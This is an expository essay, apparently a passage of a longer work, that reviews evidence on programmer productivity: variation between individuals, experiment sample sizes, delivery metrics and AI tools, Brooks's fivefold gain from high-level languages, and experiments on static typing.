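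Prechelt then gathered 1,491 work times from 614 people in 61 experiments or parts of experiments. He compared the median times of the slower and faster halves of each group. The slower half usually took up to about twice as long, though the gap was wider on programming tasks. The same comparison between the slowest and fastest quarters typically gave a ratio of 2 or 3. Most of his subjects were students, and he warned that working programmers may differ more because their training varies more. A field study of 166 professionals in 35 organisations, however, had found a ratio of 1.9 between the halves.

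### How many programmers an experiment needs

Even a twofold spread makes small experiments unreliable. Prechelt found that the standard deviation of work times, a measure of how far people typically fall from the average, was about half the average. A standard approximation then gives the number of people an experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

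*n* = 16 × (*c* / *d*)²

people, where *c* is the standard deviation divided by the average and *d* is the difference the tool makes, as a fraction of the average. With *c* at one half, this becomes 4/*d*².

| Difference in average time | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 400 |
| 14% | about 200 |
| 25% | 64 |
| 50% | 16 |

The 14% row matters because 14% was the median effect Prechelt found after subtracting an estimate of the part due to chance. His groups averaged 11 people, which is large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 60% or more. He calculated that even experiments with at least 12 people in each group had, on average, less than a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. An experiment that found no significant effect may therefore have missed a useful one.

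Small experiments can also exaggerate a tool's effect. If the group using the tool happens to include two fast programmers, the tool looks better than it is, and such accidents average out less in a small group. Prechelt found larger effects in smaller groups, as one would expect if chance were inflating them. Anyone who collects only the striking results from small trials will overestimate how much tools help.

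Testing each person both with and without the tool, as Sackman and colleagues did with their two conditions, greatly reduces the number of people needed. If people's times on two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, about 100 people are enough to detect a 14% difference, compared with 400 split into two groups. But nobody can debug the same program for the first time twice, so the experimenter needs two tasks, and one will usually be harder. In the 1968 experiment, the algebra program took much longer than the maze. The researchers had to give each problem to half the group under each condition, and the difference between the problems still added to the spread.

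### Delivery measures, commits and pull requests

Companies rarely run experiments, but their development tools log every commit (a saved set of changes), pull request and release. These counts are easy to collect, though they have the same main fault as lines of code, which is that the unit has no fixed size. A programmer who splits one change into three pull requests triples the count. A week spent finding the one wrong line in the payroll program adds a single pull request, and a week spent reviewing colleagues' work may add none.

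Programmers also change their behaviour when they know that managers are watching the counts. Spooner (1982), in *A Study of Quantitative Measurements of Programmer Productivity*, a thesis for a US Navy software organisation, warned that managers who reward speed above ease of maintenance should expect programs that arrive quickly but are hard to understand. He found that very few productivity measures took quality into account. In his example, a person who delivers five faulty programs in a day is less productive than one who delivers a single correct program in five days.

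DORA, a research programme on software delivery that now belongs to Google, measures releases instead of code. Its four best-known measures are how often a team releases software, how long a committed change takes to reach users, what share of releases cause a failure, and how long the team takes to recover from one. The last two reflect quality, which is an improvement on counting commits. But the second measure starts only when a programmer commits a change, so it leaves out a month spent working out what the tax rules require. Brooks thought most of the difficulty lay in this kind of work. The measures also count a trivial release the same as a valuable one.

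In *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021), Forsgren, Storey and colleagues argued that no single measure is enough. SPACE stands for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. They advised organisations to choose measures from at least three of these five dimensions and to include developers' own reports. This guards against rewarding one number at the expense of everything else, but it provides no way to weigh the measures against each other. If a tool raises activity by 30% and lowers satisfaction by 10%, the framework can't show whether the team became more productive. Self-reports can also be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

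AI tools make activity counts even less reliable, because they make it easier to produce the things being counted. Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use completed 21% more tasks than those on teams with light use, but merged 98% more pull requests. The apparent gain therefore depends on which is counted. Reviews also took 91% longer. The teams had not adopted AI at random, so these differences may have other causes. DORA's 2025 survey found that greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but also with less stable software, which is another reason to look at failures alongside volume.

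The task mix also inflates the counts. The programmer whose tool made coding ten times faster went from 20 hours' worth of coding a week to 240, measured at her old speed. If her pull requests grow in proportion, the count rises twelvefold, although the value of her week rises at most 6.4 times. When a coding agent opens pull requests under her name, the count may not even reflect how she spends her time.

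### Tests for evidence about tools

A study of a programming tool should hold the output fixed, either by timing the same task with and without the tool or by measuring output in a unit that the tool can't inflate. It should time the whole job, including design, checking and repair, and hold the finished work to the same standard with and without the tool. Someone other than the tool's users should decide which tasks they do with it, preferably at random, because people choose a tool for the jobs it suits. The study should include enough people to detect an effect of the size in question, and its result should describe typical people rather than the best and worst.

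The gain from a tool also depends on what it replaced. A terminal helps more when the alternative is a two-hour wait than when it is a five-minute one, and the gain from an AI assistant depends on how good the other tools already are. Few studies will pass every test, but a flaw does less harm when we know which way it biases the result. For example, counting lines per month understates the benefit of a more concise language, while counting pull requests probably overstates the benefit of AI.

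Brooks's forecast is easier to test in one respect. A tool that cut the time for a job by nine tenths would show up clearly in an experiment with about five people in each group, despite the differences between programmers. But a tenfold gain on a two-hour exercise with a clear specification would be weak evidence of a similar gain on a two-year project, where most of the work may be deciding what to build.

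## How much faster did high-level languages make programmers than assembly?

Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with a fivefold gain in productivity, but he cited no measurement. Most of the evidence dates from 1957 to 1969 and consists of one programmer's account of a small job, a contractor's cost records, some statistics on completed projects and a calculation by Brooks himself.

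### What a compiler takes over

A compiler is a program that translates a high-level language into machine instructions. John Backus led the IBM group that built the compiler for FORTRAN, the first high-level language to come into wide use. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), Backus recalled that before 1954 almost all programmers worked in machine or assembly language and spent much of their effort getting around the computers' shortcomings. For example, some machines had an instruction for "and" but none for "or".

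In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), Backus, Beeber and colleagues introduced the language with a formula from school algebra, one root of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. In FORTRAN it takes a single statement:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

The double asterisk raises a number to a power, and SQRTF takes a square root. A programmer working by hand on the IBM 704, the computer the group was writing for, could do the same calculation in twelve instructions:

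| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `LDQ A` | Load A into the multiplier register |
| `FMP C` | Multiply it by C, leaving the product in the accumulator |
| `STO PROD` | Save the product in memory |
| `CLA B` | Load B into the accumulator |
| `FDP TWO` | Divide it by 2, leaving B/2 in the multiplier register |
| `STQ HALF` | Save B/2 in memory |
| `FMP HALF` | Multiply B/2 by itself |
| `FSB PROD` | Subtract the saved product |
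| `TSX SQRT,4` | Branch to the square-root routine, keeping the place to return to in an index register |
| `FSB HALF` | Subtract B/2 |
| `FDP A` | Divide by A |
| `STQ ROOT` | Save the answer |

The assembly programmer has to remember that the 704 leaves a product in one register and a quotient in another, and has to find memory for the intermediate results and for the number 2. None of this is part of the algebra, and the FORTRAN programmer leaves it to the compiler. The compiler also calculates B/2 only once, although it appears twice in the formula.

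Long lists of numbers need more of this bookkeeping. To repeat a calculation for 1,000 values, a FORTRAN programmer writes one DO statement. In assembly, she puts a count in an index register, changes it on every pass, tests whether it has reached the end, and branches back if it hasn't. The machine uses the register to step through memory addresses. The 704 had only three index registers, so in a complicated program she also had to decide which counts to keep there and which to move to memory. The FORTRAN compiler first produced a program for an imaginary machine with as many index registers as it needed. It then simulated a run to estimate how often each part would execute, and assigned the three real registers to minimize transfers to and from memory.

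Backus's group put most of its work into making the translated programs fast. Earlier systems of this kind had slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, and Backus believed programmers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran at half the speed of handwritten ones. Users later found that FORTRAN programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones, which is an efficiency close to 1 in the terms Kennedy and colleagues used. Programmers therefore saved hours of work with little loss of speed.

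### The FORTRAN records

Before they had a compiler, Backus and colleagues expected FORTRAN to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the work they had previously taken. They wrote that preparing the problem accounted for about two thirds of the cost of solving most scientific problems on large computers, and that planning, writing and debugging the program took more than 90% of the elapsed time. In many cases, they added, working out a general plan was a small job compared with coding it.

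In one job they described, a programmer attended a one-day course, spent some more time with the manual and wrote a program of 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The 704 translated it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The output was wrong, but by studying it he traced the error to one of his statements, and rewriting that statement gave him a correct program. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

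Each statement therefore replaced about 21 instructions. The programmer coded the job in four hours and guessed that coding it by hand would have taken three days. With eight-hour days, the coding went six times as fast. His guess leaves out debugging by hand, and including it would raise the gain. Counting the course would lower the gain to about two times, though he only had to take the course once. Backus and colleagues warned that one case seldom measures a system well, especially when the system's developers choose it.

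The job also seems to have suited FORTRAN unusually well. Backus reported in *Automatic Programming* (1958) that one statement produced seven machine instructions on average, excluding subroutines. A program for proving theorems in geometry, which its programmers expected to run to 16,000 instructions, needed 3,000 to 4,800 statements, or three to five instructions per statement.

Backus had better evidence in the same paper from the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract. Most 704 sites couldn't give accurate figures for programming costs, but the corporation had kept careful records of programming time and of machine time used in debugging. It had done many jobs in FORTRAN and many in symbolic machine language, the 704's assembly language. On average, a debugged machine instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN.

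Dividing by machine instructions avoids the problem with counting lines, because the two methods produced programs of about the same length for a given job. But the company was comparing different jobs, and if it used FORTRAN mainly for problems full of formulas, the gain on an average job would have been smaller. Backus also wrote that the elapsed time for programming had often fallen by a factor of ten, but he gave no records to support this, and "often" may cover only the favorable cases.

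Backus put programming and debugging at between half and three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem when people worked in symbolic language. Making that part four times cheaper therefore makes the whole problem 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper to solve.

### Where Brooks's factor of five came from

Brooks derived the factor of five in *Calling the Shot* from two sets of productivity rates for large systems. The groups that wrote OS/360 in assembly language produced 600 to 800 debugged instructions per person-year on control programs, which manage the machine itself, and 2,000 to 3,000 on language translators. John Harr reported similar rates for programmers at Bell Telephone Laboratories writing software for electronic telephone exchanges. They produced about 600 words per person-year on control programs and 2,200 on translators, where a word is the memory that holds one instruction.

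The FORTRAN compiler took about 18 person-years and came to about 25,000 instructions. That is roughly 1,400 instructions per person-year, which is below the OS/360 range for translators.

Brooks had only one productivity rate for high-level languages. It came from Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric were building almost entirely in the high-level language PL/I. Brooks reported from Corbató, a member of the design team, that Multics programmers averaged 1,200 debugged lines per person-year. That number falls between the assembly rates for control programs and for translators, both of which Multics included. But each PL/I line corresponded to three to five words of handwritten code, so the Multics rate was equivalent to 3,600 to 6,000 words a year. Brooks concluded that a suitable high-level language may increase productivity "as much as five times".

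The result depends heavily on which assembly programmers one compares them with.

| Assembly work | Words per person-year | Gain if a PL/I line replaces 3 words | Gain if it replaces 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS/360 control programs | 600–800 | 4.5–6 | 7.5–10 |
| Bell control programs | 600 | 6 | 10 |
| OS/360 translators | 2,000–3,000 | 1.2–1.8 | 2–3 |
| Bell translators | 2,200 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
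| An even match with Multics, as Brooks assumed | 1,200 | 3 | 5 |

Brooks's method thus gives three to five, and he quoted the top of the range. By 1986 he was reporting five as the minimum.

### Did Multics programmers really write 1,200 lines a year?

In *Notes and References*, Brooks cited a lecture Corbató gave at the opening of a Honeywell technology centre in 1968. In the edited transcript, which MIT circulated as *Sensitive Issues in the Design of Multi-Use Systems*, Corbató (1968) called a hundred lines of debugged code per person-month a very realistic estimate for a real project. That is 1,200 lines per person-year, which is probably how Brooks got his figure.

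Corbató had checked the rule against CTSS, MIT's earlier time-sharing system. An average of ten people had worked on it for 48 months and produced 48,000 words of code, or 100 per person-month. But he was counting words, so the check isn't evidence about lines of a high-level language. For Multics, he had only a forecast that the figures would be reasonable once the team finished, after an average of thirty people had worked for 48 months. Brooks treated this forecast as a result.

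A second talk from the same spring, *PL/I As a Tool for System Programming*, allows a rough reconstruction. In it, Corbató projected that the finished system would have about 3,000 pages of source code, and said that the staff had grown roughly steadily from zero to about 50 people over five years. That averages 25 people, or 125 person-years in total, which gives 24 pages per person-year. He didn't give the number of lines on a page. At 50 lines the rate is 1,200 lines per person-year, the same as Brooks's number. At 40 lines it is 960, and at 60 it is 1,440.

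The match shows that Corbató's figures are consistent with each other. It doesn't independently confirm the rate, because he gave both talks while the system was still unfinished, and the figure of 50 lines is an assumption. The 3,000 pages also excluded the language translators that were to run on the system, while the staff may have included people who worked on the compiler.

Corbató's figures also allow a comparison in words instead of lines of code. He expected the supervisor, the central part of Multics, to take about half a million words, written at 4,000 words per person-year. That is five to seven times the OS/360 rate for control programs, the closest match for a supervisor. But Corbató judged the compiler's output to be about twice as bad as handwritten code. If he meant twice as long, a handwritten supervisor would have needed only about 250,000 words, and the gain falls to between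 2.5 and 3.3 times.

Other differences between the projects affect all these ratios. The Multics team worked on CTSS, so some of its advantage may have come from time-sharing, which Brooks counted as a separate breakthrough. The programmers also differed, and Corbató thought that programmers in a given situation could easily vary tenfold. Size matters too, because researchers at the System Development Corporation found that effort grew with the number of instructions raised to the power 1.5. By that rule, a system four times as large takes eight times the effort, so its programmers each write half as many instructions a year, whatever language they use.

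### Is the number of lines a day really constant?

Brooks's calculation assumes that programmers write statements at the same rate in any language. If they do, a language in which one statement replaces five instructions makes them five times as productive. Brooks found a constant rate reasonable because each statement takes a certain amount of thought and offers a certain number of chances for error. Corbató based the same claim on his team's experience. Brooks also cited W. M. Taliaffero, who had found a constant rate of 2,400 statements a year in assembler, FORTRAN and COBOL.

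The FORTRAN records suggest a smaller gain than this rule predicts. The programmer in the 1957 case spent about five minutes on each FORTRAN statement and estimated that he would have spent about a minute and a half on each handwritten instruction. If he had written statements as fast as instructions, he would have finished in a little over an hour instead of four. The Service Bureau Corporation's costs suggest the same on a larger scale. If a statement produced seven instructions and each instruction cost a quarter as much as before, a statement cost 1.75 times as much as a handwritten instruction. That ratio is approximate because the figure of seven instructions comes from other sites.

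A FORTRAN statement probably takes longer to write than an assembly instruction because it still contains the essential part of the work. A programmer writing the formula for the root has to get the algebra right once in either language. With FORTRAN, the programmer no longer writes the instructions that only move numbers between registers and memory, and those were presumably the quickest to write. Counting the instructions eliminated therefore overstates the time saved.

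### Studies of many projects

Nelson (1966), in *Management Handbook for the Estimation of Computer Programming Costs*, analysed 169 completed programming projects at the System Development Corporation. He divided them by application, computer size, and whether the programmers had used a machine-oriented or a high-level language. Brooks cited the handbook for a threefold productivity gain from high-level languages, and noted that the standard deviations were wide. Nelson also warned of large standard errors and told managers to use the results to supplement their own judgement.

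Nelson's figures cover designing, coding and testing the program. They leave out analysing what the wider system should do beforehand and fitting the program into it afterwards. A compiler would presumably help less with that work, so a threefold gain on the tasks Nelson counted would be a smaller gain on the whole job.

Harrison and Adrangi (1986), in *The Role of Programming Language in Estimating Software Development Costs*, observed that researchers had made relatively few attempts to quantify how programming language affects effort. They analysed 279 US Department of Defense projects written in assembly language, COBOL, FORTRAN or PL/I. Their findings suggested that any of the high-level languages reduced the effort for a project of a given size. This supports Brooks's claim that high-level languages made programmers more productive, but doesn't show how many times faster they became.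 If size meant lines of code, the true advantage is larger than the comparison shows, because a high-level program needs fewer lines to do the same task.

In both studies, project managers had chosen the language. A team that stayed with assembly in the 1960s may have done so because its program had to fit into a small memory or run very fast, and such programs are harder to write in any language. That difference would make the advantage of high-level languages look larger than it was.

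An experiment could have removed this problem by giving two groups the same task and assigning the language at random. By the formula used with Prechelt's data, about seven people in each group would have been enough to detect a fourfold difference. None of the evidence Brooks cited for the factor of five came from such an experiment. The 1968 study by Sackman and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the language either, because it was designed to vary access to the computer.

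### How much of the five anyone measured

The assembly rates in Brooks's calculation came from completed work at IBM and Bell. The PL/I rate was a rule of thumb that its author expected Multics to match, and the figure of three to five words per line was an estimate. Brooks's fivefold gain therefore rests on measurements of assembly work but not of PL/I work. The Service Bureau Corporation's fourfold saving and Nelson's threefold gain rest on measurements of both assembly and high-level languages, although neither compared like with like. A gain of three to four times is better supported for designing, coding and debugging a program, and five times is possible for work that resembled the Multics supervisor.

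Brooks also says that coding is only a sixth of the job, which limits the gain from faster coding alone to a factor of 1.2. A gain of even three would then require that working in assembly language also slowed down testing, debugging and design. Corbató's account suggests that it did. He found that PL/I programmers made rather few errors once they had learned the language, and that skilled people who knew the machine well no longer wanted to write machine code because they made too many mistakes in it.

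The largest benefit Corbató described was in redesign. One programmer, not working full time, reworked the program that managed the high-speed drum in less than a month and cut it from 50,000 words to 10,000, though he had not completely checked it. Two others spent less than two months on a 65,000-word program for controlling input and output. They dropped perhaps a tenth of its features, halved its length, and made it five or ten times faster in critical places. Lines written per year would not measure these gains, since the programmers left the system with less code. Corbató acknowledged that almost any compiler might have made the programs as easy to change.

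Corbató also described problems with PL/I. Two programmers and a few helpers expected to build a temporary compiler in six months, but they needed more than fifteen to make one that was barely usable. Others spent another eighteen months improving it because the vendor's compiler never arrived. A typical good programmer's first attempt in PL/I was five to ten times less efficient than hand-coded assembly, partly because people didn't realise how much work a short statement could trigger. Asked whether he would choose PL/I again, Corbató said he wasn't sure, and that he would probably use FORTRAN if he had a firm deadline.

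If high-level languages removed only accidental difficulty, a threefold gain means that difficulty had taken at least two thirds of the time spent on that work, and a fourfold gain means at least three quarters. This fits what Backus and colleagues remarked, that planning was often a small job compared with coding. These shares apply to programmers who were managing three index registers by hand, not to those who already had a compiler.

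## Do static types or the choice of language make a measurable difference?

Brooks expected that once programmers had moved from assembly to high-level languages, further improvements in languages would bring much smaller gains. Researchers have tested this by comparing how long people take to write the same program in different high-level languages. They have also changed a single feature, usually static typing, while keeping the rest of the language the same.

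### One program in seven languages

*An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (Prechelt, 2000) analysed 80 versions of one program, written by 74 programmers. The program has to find every sequence of dictionary words that spells out a given telephone number, where most digits stand for two or three letters.

Master's students in computer science wrote the C, C++ and Java programs in 1997 and 1998, during an experiment on a training method for programmers. They chose their own language, and the experimenter recorded their hours. Volunteers from internet newsgroups wrote the other programs in late 1999, in four languages that Prechelt called "scripting languages", and reported their own hours. Programmers usually don't have to declare the types of variables in these languages.

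His raw data give these medians, with comments and blank lines left out of the length:

| Language | Programs | Median hours | Median lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 8.2 | 244 |
| C++ | 11 | 11.2 | 243 |
| Java | 24 | 9.8 | 245 |
| Perl | 13 | 2.8 | 74 |
| Python | 13 | 2.8 | 82 |
| Rexx | 4 | 5.5 | 122 |
| Tcl | 10 | 3.9 | 102 |

The median working time was 10.0 hours for the three conventional languages together and 3.1 hours for the scripting languages, a ratio of 3.2. Prechelt thought the true advantage was about twofold, because several things favoured the volunteers. Some had thought about the problem for days before they started timing themselves, and some only estimated their hours. They also had the main test data and the correct answers, while the students had to pass an acceptance test on data they hadn't seen.

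Prechelt checked the hours that volunteers reported against the old rule that programmers write the same number of lines an hour in any language. The medians were between 22 and 31 lines an hour for every language except Python, so he concluded that the volunteers had underreported their hours modestly at most. But the rule may not hold, because the FORTRAN records suggest that a line that does more work also takes longer to write. If that is true of scripting languages, the volunteers should have written fewer lines an hour than the students, and their similar rate could mean that they left some hours out.

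The difference in length came largely from how people solved the problem. Most of the volunteers stored each word under its number in an associative array, a built-in structure that finds an item from its key, so the language did most of the searching. Nearly all the students wrote their own search, either scanning a list or building a tree of digits. Java and C++ had similar structures in their libraries, but none of the students used them.

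Athaydes later tried the same task in a newer version of Java and reported his results in *Revisiting Prechelt's paper and follow-ups comparing Java, Lisp, C/C++ and scripting languages*. His first program, which used a tree of digits, took about 3.5 hours and 167 lines. He then translated a 74-line Lisp program that used an associative array, and the Java version took 99 lines. He is only one programmer, and Java had improved for two decades by then. Still, his result suggests that much of the gap in length reflects which solution the programmer thought of, although a language may influence that by making one solution the obvious one.

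Programmers using the same language also differed widely. The slower half took 2.1 times as long as the faster half in C and C++, 2.6 times as long in Java and 3.0 times as long in the scripting languages. These ratios are smaller than the 3.2 between the two groups of languages, but larger than the twofold advantage that Prechelt thought was real. For most of the properties he measured, including running time, he found that programmers differed at least as much as languages did.

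The three conventional languages had similar programming times, and with only five C programs their order means little. Jones's table of language levels rates C++ at 6 and C at 3.5, which implies that a program should take about 1.7 times as long to write in C as in C++, but in Prechelt's data the C programmers were slightly quicker. Prechelt noted in the journal version, *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000), that the Java times were probably a little too long because the language was new and its programmers had less experience with it.

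As Brooks predicted, a twofold gain is smaller than the three- to fourfold gain from leaving assembly language, but it isn't negligible. It applies to a small program with a complete specification, and Prechelt warned against extending it to other problems. He expected the scripting languages to do worse on many of them.

### Java against C++

Phipps (1999), in *Comparing Observed Bug and Productivity Rates for Java and C++*, compared two statically typed languages, with himself as the only programmer. He kept detailed logs of two commercial projects of similar complexity, the first in C++ and the second in Java, and compared seven C++ tasks with five Java tasks.

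Phipps wrote an average of 0.93 lines a minute in C++ and 1.55 in Java. Allowing for chance, he put the gain at between 30% and 200%. He found 18 bugs per thousand lines in C++ during testing or after release and 6 in Java, and a bug found in testing took about 30 minutes to fix in C++ and 15 in Java. He suspected that memory bugs were the main reason. A C++ programmer manages memory by hand and can leave a pointer to the wrong place, a mistake that is hard to trace and that Java prevents. His logs had no separate category for memory bugs, so he couldn't confirm this.

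The comparison has weaknesses that could favor either language. Phipps was still learning his logging method during the C++ project, and he switched from a plain editor to an IDE for Java. He left out four tasks, three in C++ and one in Java, because of learning effects or faulty records. But he knew C++ well and was new to Java, which probably made Java look worse. If Java's safer memory handling did help him, the difficulty it removed was accidental.

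### What a type checker catches

Static typing means checking before a program runs that each value is used as the right kind of thing. Part of the payroll program might look like this in Python, which has dynamic typing:

```
def pay(hours, rate):
    return hours * rate

pay("12", 20)
```

The quotation marks make "12" a piece of text, perhaps because someone typed it into a web form. In Python, multiplying text by 20 repeats it 20 times, so the result is a string of 40 digits instead of 240. Python gives no error at this point, and the mistake may not show until somebody prints a payslip. A programmer can instead state the types:

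```
def pay(hours: int, rate: int) -> int:
    return hours * rate
```

A separate type checker then reports the faulty call before anyone runs the program. It can't check whether the pay rule is right. If overtime starts after 40 hours and the programmer wrote 35, the checker accepts the mistake because both are whole numbers. In Brooks's terms, the checker finds errors of representation but misses most conceptual errors.

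Types may also help by telling a reader what a piece of code expects. Somebody who has never seen `pay` can learn from its first line that it needs two whole numbers. But programmers have to write the types and sometimes work around a checker that rejects a program that would have run correctly.

### Experiments on typing

The earliest evidence is weak. In 1977 John Gannon asked 38 people to write the same program twice, once in a language with static types and once in one without types. The typed programs had 0.21 errors left on average and the others 0.64. But the task involved text, which the typeless language had no built-in way to handle, so most of the trouble came from manipulating bits. According to The Shape of Code's *Evidence for the benefits of strong typing, where is it* (2014), the order in which people used the languages mattered about twice as much as the language. Both effects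 were small compared with the differences between people.

In 1978, at the research centre Xerox PARC, J. H. Morris secretly diverted a compiler's type errors to a file so that a programmer would not see them while he worked. After finishing two programs, the programmer read the messages and found that he had already fixed every error. He thought that seeing them earlier would have made little difference on the program that was entirely his own, but would have saved half the time on the other, which used a complicated library.

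Prechelt and Tichy (1998), in *A Controlled Experiment to Assess the Benefits of Procedure Argument Type Checking*, described Morris's unpublished test and ran a controlled experiment on the same question. They compared K&R C, an older version of C that doesn't check the types of the values a programmer passes to a function, with ANSI C, which does. UC San Diego's *Discussion* gives the example of a function that expects a piece of text, a decimal number and a pointer. If a programmer passes it three whole numbers, K&R C accepts the call and ANSI C rejects it.

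Forty volunteers took part, most of them doctoral students in computer science, and the analysis covers 34 of them. Each wrote two small programs with windows and buttons, one in each version of C, using a library that few of them knew. The researchers supplied the outline of each program, so nearly all the work was finding the right library functions and passing them the right values.

The median times over both programs were almost the same, 1.3 hours with type checking and 1.35 without. There was no difference on the first program. On the second, people with type checking took 0.9 hours, about 30% less than the 1.3 hours taken by people without it. Prechelt and Tichy thought that people spent the first program struggling with the library's basic ideas, which a type checker can't help them understand.

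The finished programs also had fewer mistakes with type checking, a median of one instead of two. The whole difference came from mistakes that a type checker can detect. Serious mistakes of other kinds were about equally common in both versions.

Stefan Hanenberg got the opposite result in 2010. Wadler's *An experiment about static and dynamic type systems* (2011) reports that 49 people wrote a simple parser, a program that works out the structure of a text, in a language Hanenberg created for the experiment. Of these, 25 used a dynamically typed version and 24 a statically typed one. The dynamic group finished the first part, a scanner that splits the text into words and symbols, in 5.2 hours on average, and the static group took significantly longer. After 27 hours, Hanenberg compared how many tests each parser passed. It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic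 Type Systems* (2012) reports no statistically significant difference in quality.

### When types helped

Hanenberg and several colleagues then tried to find out which tasks benefit from static types. In *Static Type Systems (Sometimes) have a Positive Impact on the Usability*, Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues (2012) gave 27 students in Germany and Chile a library of 35 classes, each a template for one kind of object. The library had no comments, examples or manual, so the students could learn about it only from its code. They completed five short tasks that involved creating the right objects and connecting them. They worked in Java, which has static types, and in Groovy, a closely related language, with the types removed.

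| Task | Classes to find | Faster language |
|---|---|---|
| Create one object | 1 | Java |
| Create a tree display with a name | 3 | Groovy |
| Set up a converter for the tree | 3 | Groovy |
| Add an item through a structure that contains copies of itself | 3 | Java |
| Build a menu with a command | 6 | Java |

The researchers had expected students to work faster in Java on every task except the first, where they expected no difference. Students were faster in Java on that task too, which the researchers attributed to their experience with the language. Types helped when there were many classes to find or when the structure was hard to guess. On the simpler tasks, students using Groovy seem to have guessed, run the program and used the error messages to correct their code, while students using Java spent longer reading class definitions they didn't need. The number of switches between files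 followed the same pattern as working times.

The result is less firm than it looks in the table. Each student did every task in one language and then again in the other, with a second library that had the same structure but different names. For each task, only one of the two groups showed a clear difference, and it was always the group that used the faster language second, when practice would also have helped. Mayer and colleagues argue that practice and the effect of the language cancelled out in the other group. That is plausible, but too little data could also explain the lack of a clear difference. When they compared only the first attempts, the language made no overall difference, although its effect varied with the task.

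Other experiments from the same group fit the idea that static types help with particular kinds of work. In one, having to convert values from one type to another slowed 21 people writing very short Java programs, but the effect was no longer detectable above eleven lines of code. In two others, with 31 and 33 people, static types made it quicker to fix type errors but had no measurable effect on the time taken to fix errors in the program's logic, as Brooks's division between accidental and essential difficulty would predict.

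*How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability* (Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2014) tested whether good documentation could replace static types, as it might if types help mainly by documenting code. Participants worked in Dart, where types are optional, with a library for arranging deliveries. Some had static types and some didn't, and half of each group also received a written guide with examples. The guide increased the advantage of static types because people without them gained less from it. Perhaps the guide explained the overall design while the types clarified the details, but the researchers treated their explanations as tentative.

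Most of these experiments used a plain text editor. Mayer and colleagues chose one because Eclipse, the usual IDE, supported Java much better than Groovy. This kept the comparison fair, but it may have hidden part of the benefit of static types, because an IDE uses types to suggest which functions a programmer can call. An IDE could also shrink the benefit by making it easier to look things up without types. Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014) repeated the comparison of Java and Groovy with Eclipse, and static types still made an unfamiliar library easier to use.

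*Type Systems And Programmers* (2015), a master's thesis from Denmark, compared typed and untyped versions of a library in Dart and got an inconclusive result. The developers interviewed for the thesis said that static types document code and act as a kind of contract with colleagues, and that dynamic typing makes development faster.

### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

By the formula for experiment size used with Prechelt's data, these studies could reliably detect only large differences. In Prechelt and Tichy's second task, 15 people had type checking and 19 did not. With a typical spread of working times, an experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 50% or more. For Hanenberg's 2010 groups, the threshold was about 40%. Thirty people would be too few to detect a 10% saving even if each person were tested under both conditions,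 as in several of the later experiments.

The positive results may also be too large, because small experiments tend to exaggerate effects. The 30% saving in Prechelt and Tichy's second task is one of ten measurements they reported, and it disappears when the two tasks are combined.

The participants were mostly students, working for hours on code they would never see again. Supporters of static types claim the largest benefits for programs that many people change over many years, so short tasks may understate them. Other features of the experiments favour types. Mayer and colleagues designed their library with types and then removed them, so the untyped version made no use of what dynamic languages do well. They also built their tasks around finding the right class, which takes much less work for a programmer who already knows the library.

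These weaknesses could not hide a very large effect. If static types doubled people's speed on ordinary tasks, even groups of 16 would usually be enough to detect it. The experiments find savings that large only for narrow activities, if at all. The results support Brooks's view that features added to high-level languages improve productivity much less than the first move away from assembly language did, though they don't show that the gain is zero.

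### Bugs and program length in public code

Studies of public code can use far larger samples than experiments, but researchers cannot control who wrote what. In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues analysed 729 GitHub projects, with about 29,000 authors and 1.5 million commits in 17 languages. They identified bug fixes from words such as "error" and "fix" in the programmers' descriptions of their changes. After allowing for the size, age and history of each project, they reported that language design had a significant but modest effect on quality. Languages with stricter type rules did slightly better, but the size of the project and the team mattered far more.

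Emery Berger and colleagues tried to reproduce the study in 2019 and succeeded only in part. Some of the code was missing, and some files were misclassified. For example, the original researchers had counted files ending in ".ts" as TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types, but many of them held translations of on-screen text. The keyword search had also mislabelled many commits as bug fixes. After corrections, the number of languages with a reliable link to bugs fell from 11 to 4, and the remaining effects were very small.

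A narrower 2017 study by Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr is easier to interpret. They took 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects, went back to the code just before each fix, and added types by hand. Two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript, each detected 15% of the bugs. These bugs had survived testing and review, so the figure leaves out mistakes that a checker would have caught while programmers were still writing the code.

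Developers in the Microsoft survey spent 14% of a typical day fixing bugs. If the detectable 15% of bugs take as long to fix as the others, avoiding them would save roughly 2% of a developer's time, before subtracting the time it takes to write the types. This estimate leaves out the harm that bugs do to users before anyone fixes them, which may matter more than the developer's time.

Sebastian Nanz and Carlo Furia used Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers post solutions to the same tasks in many languages. Their 2015 study covered eight languages. They found that programs in scripting and functional languages were shorter, and that programs in compiled languages with strict types were less likely to fail when run. (A functional language builds programs mainly out of mathematical functions.)

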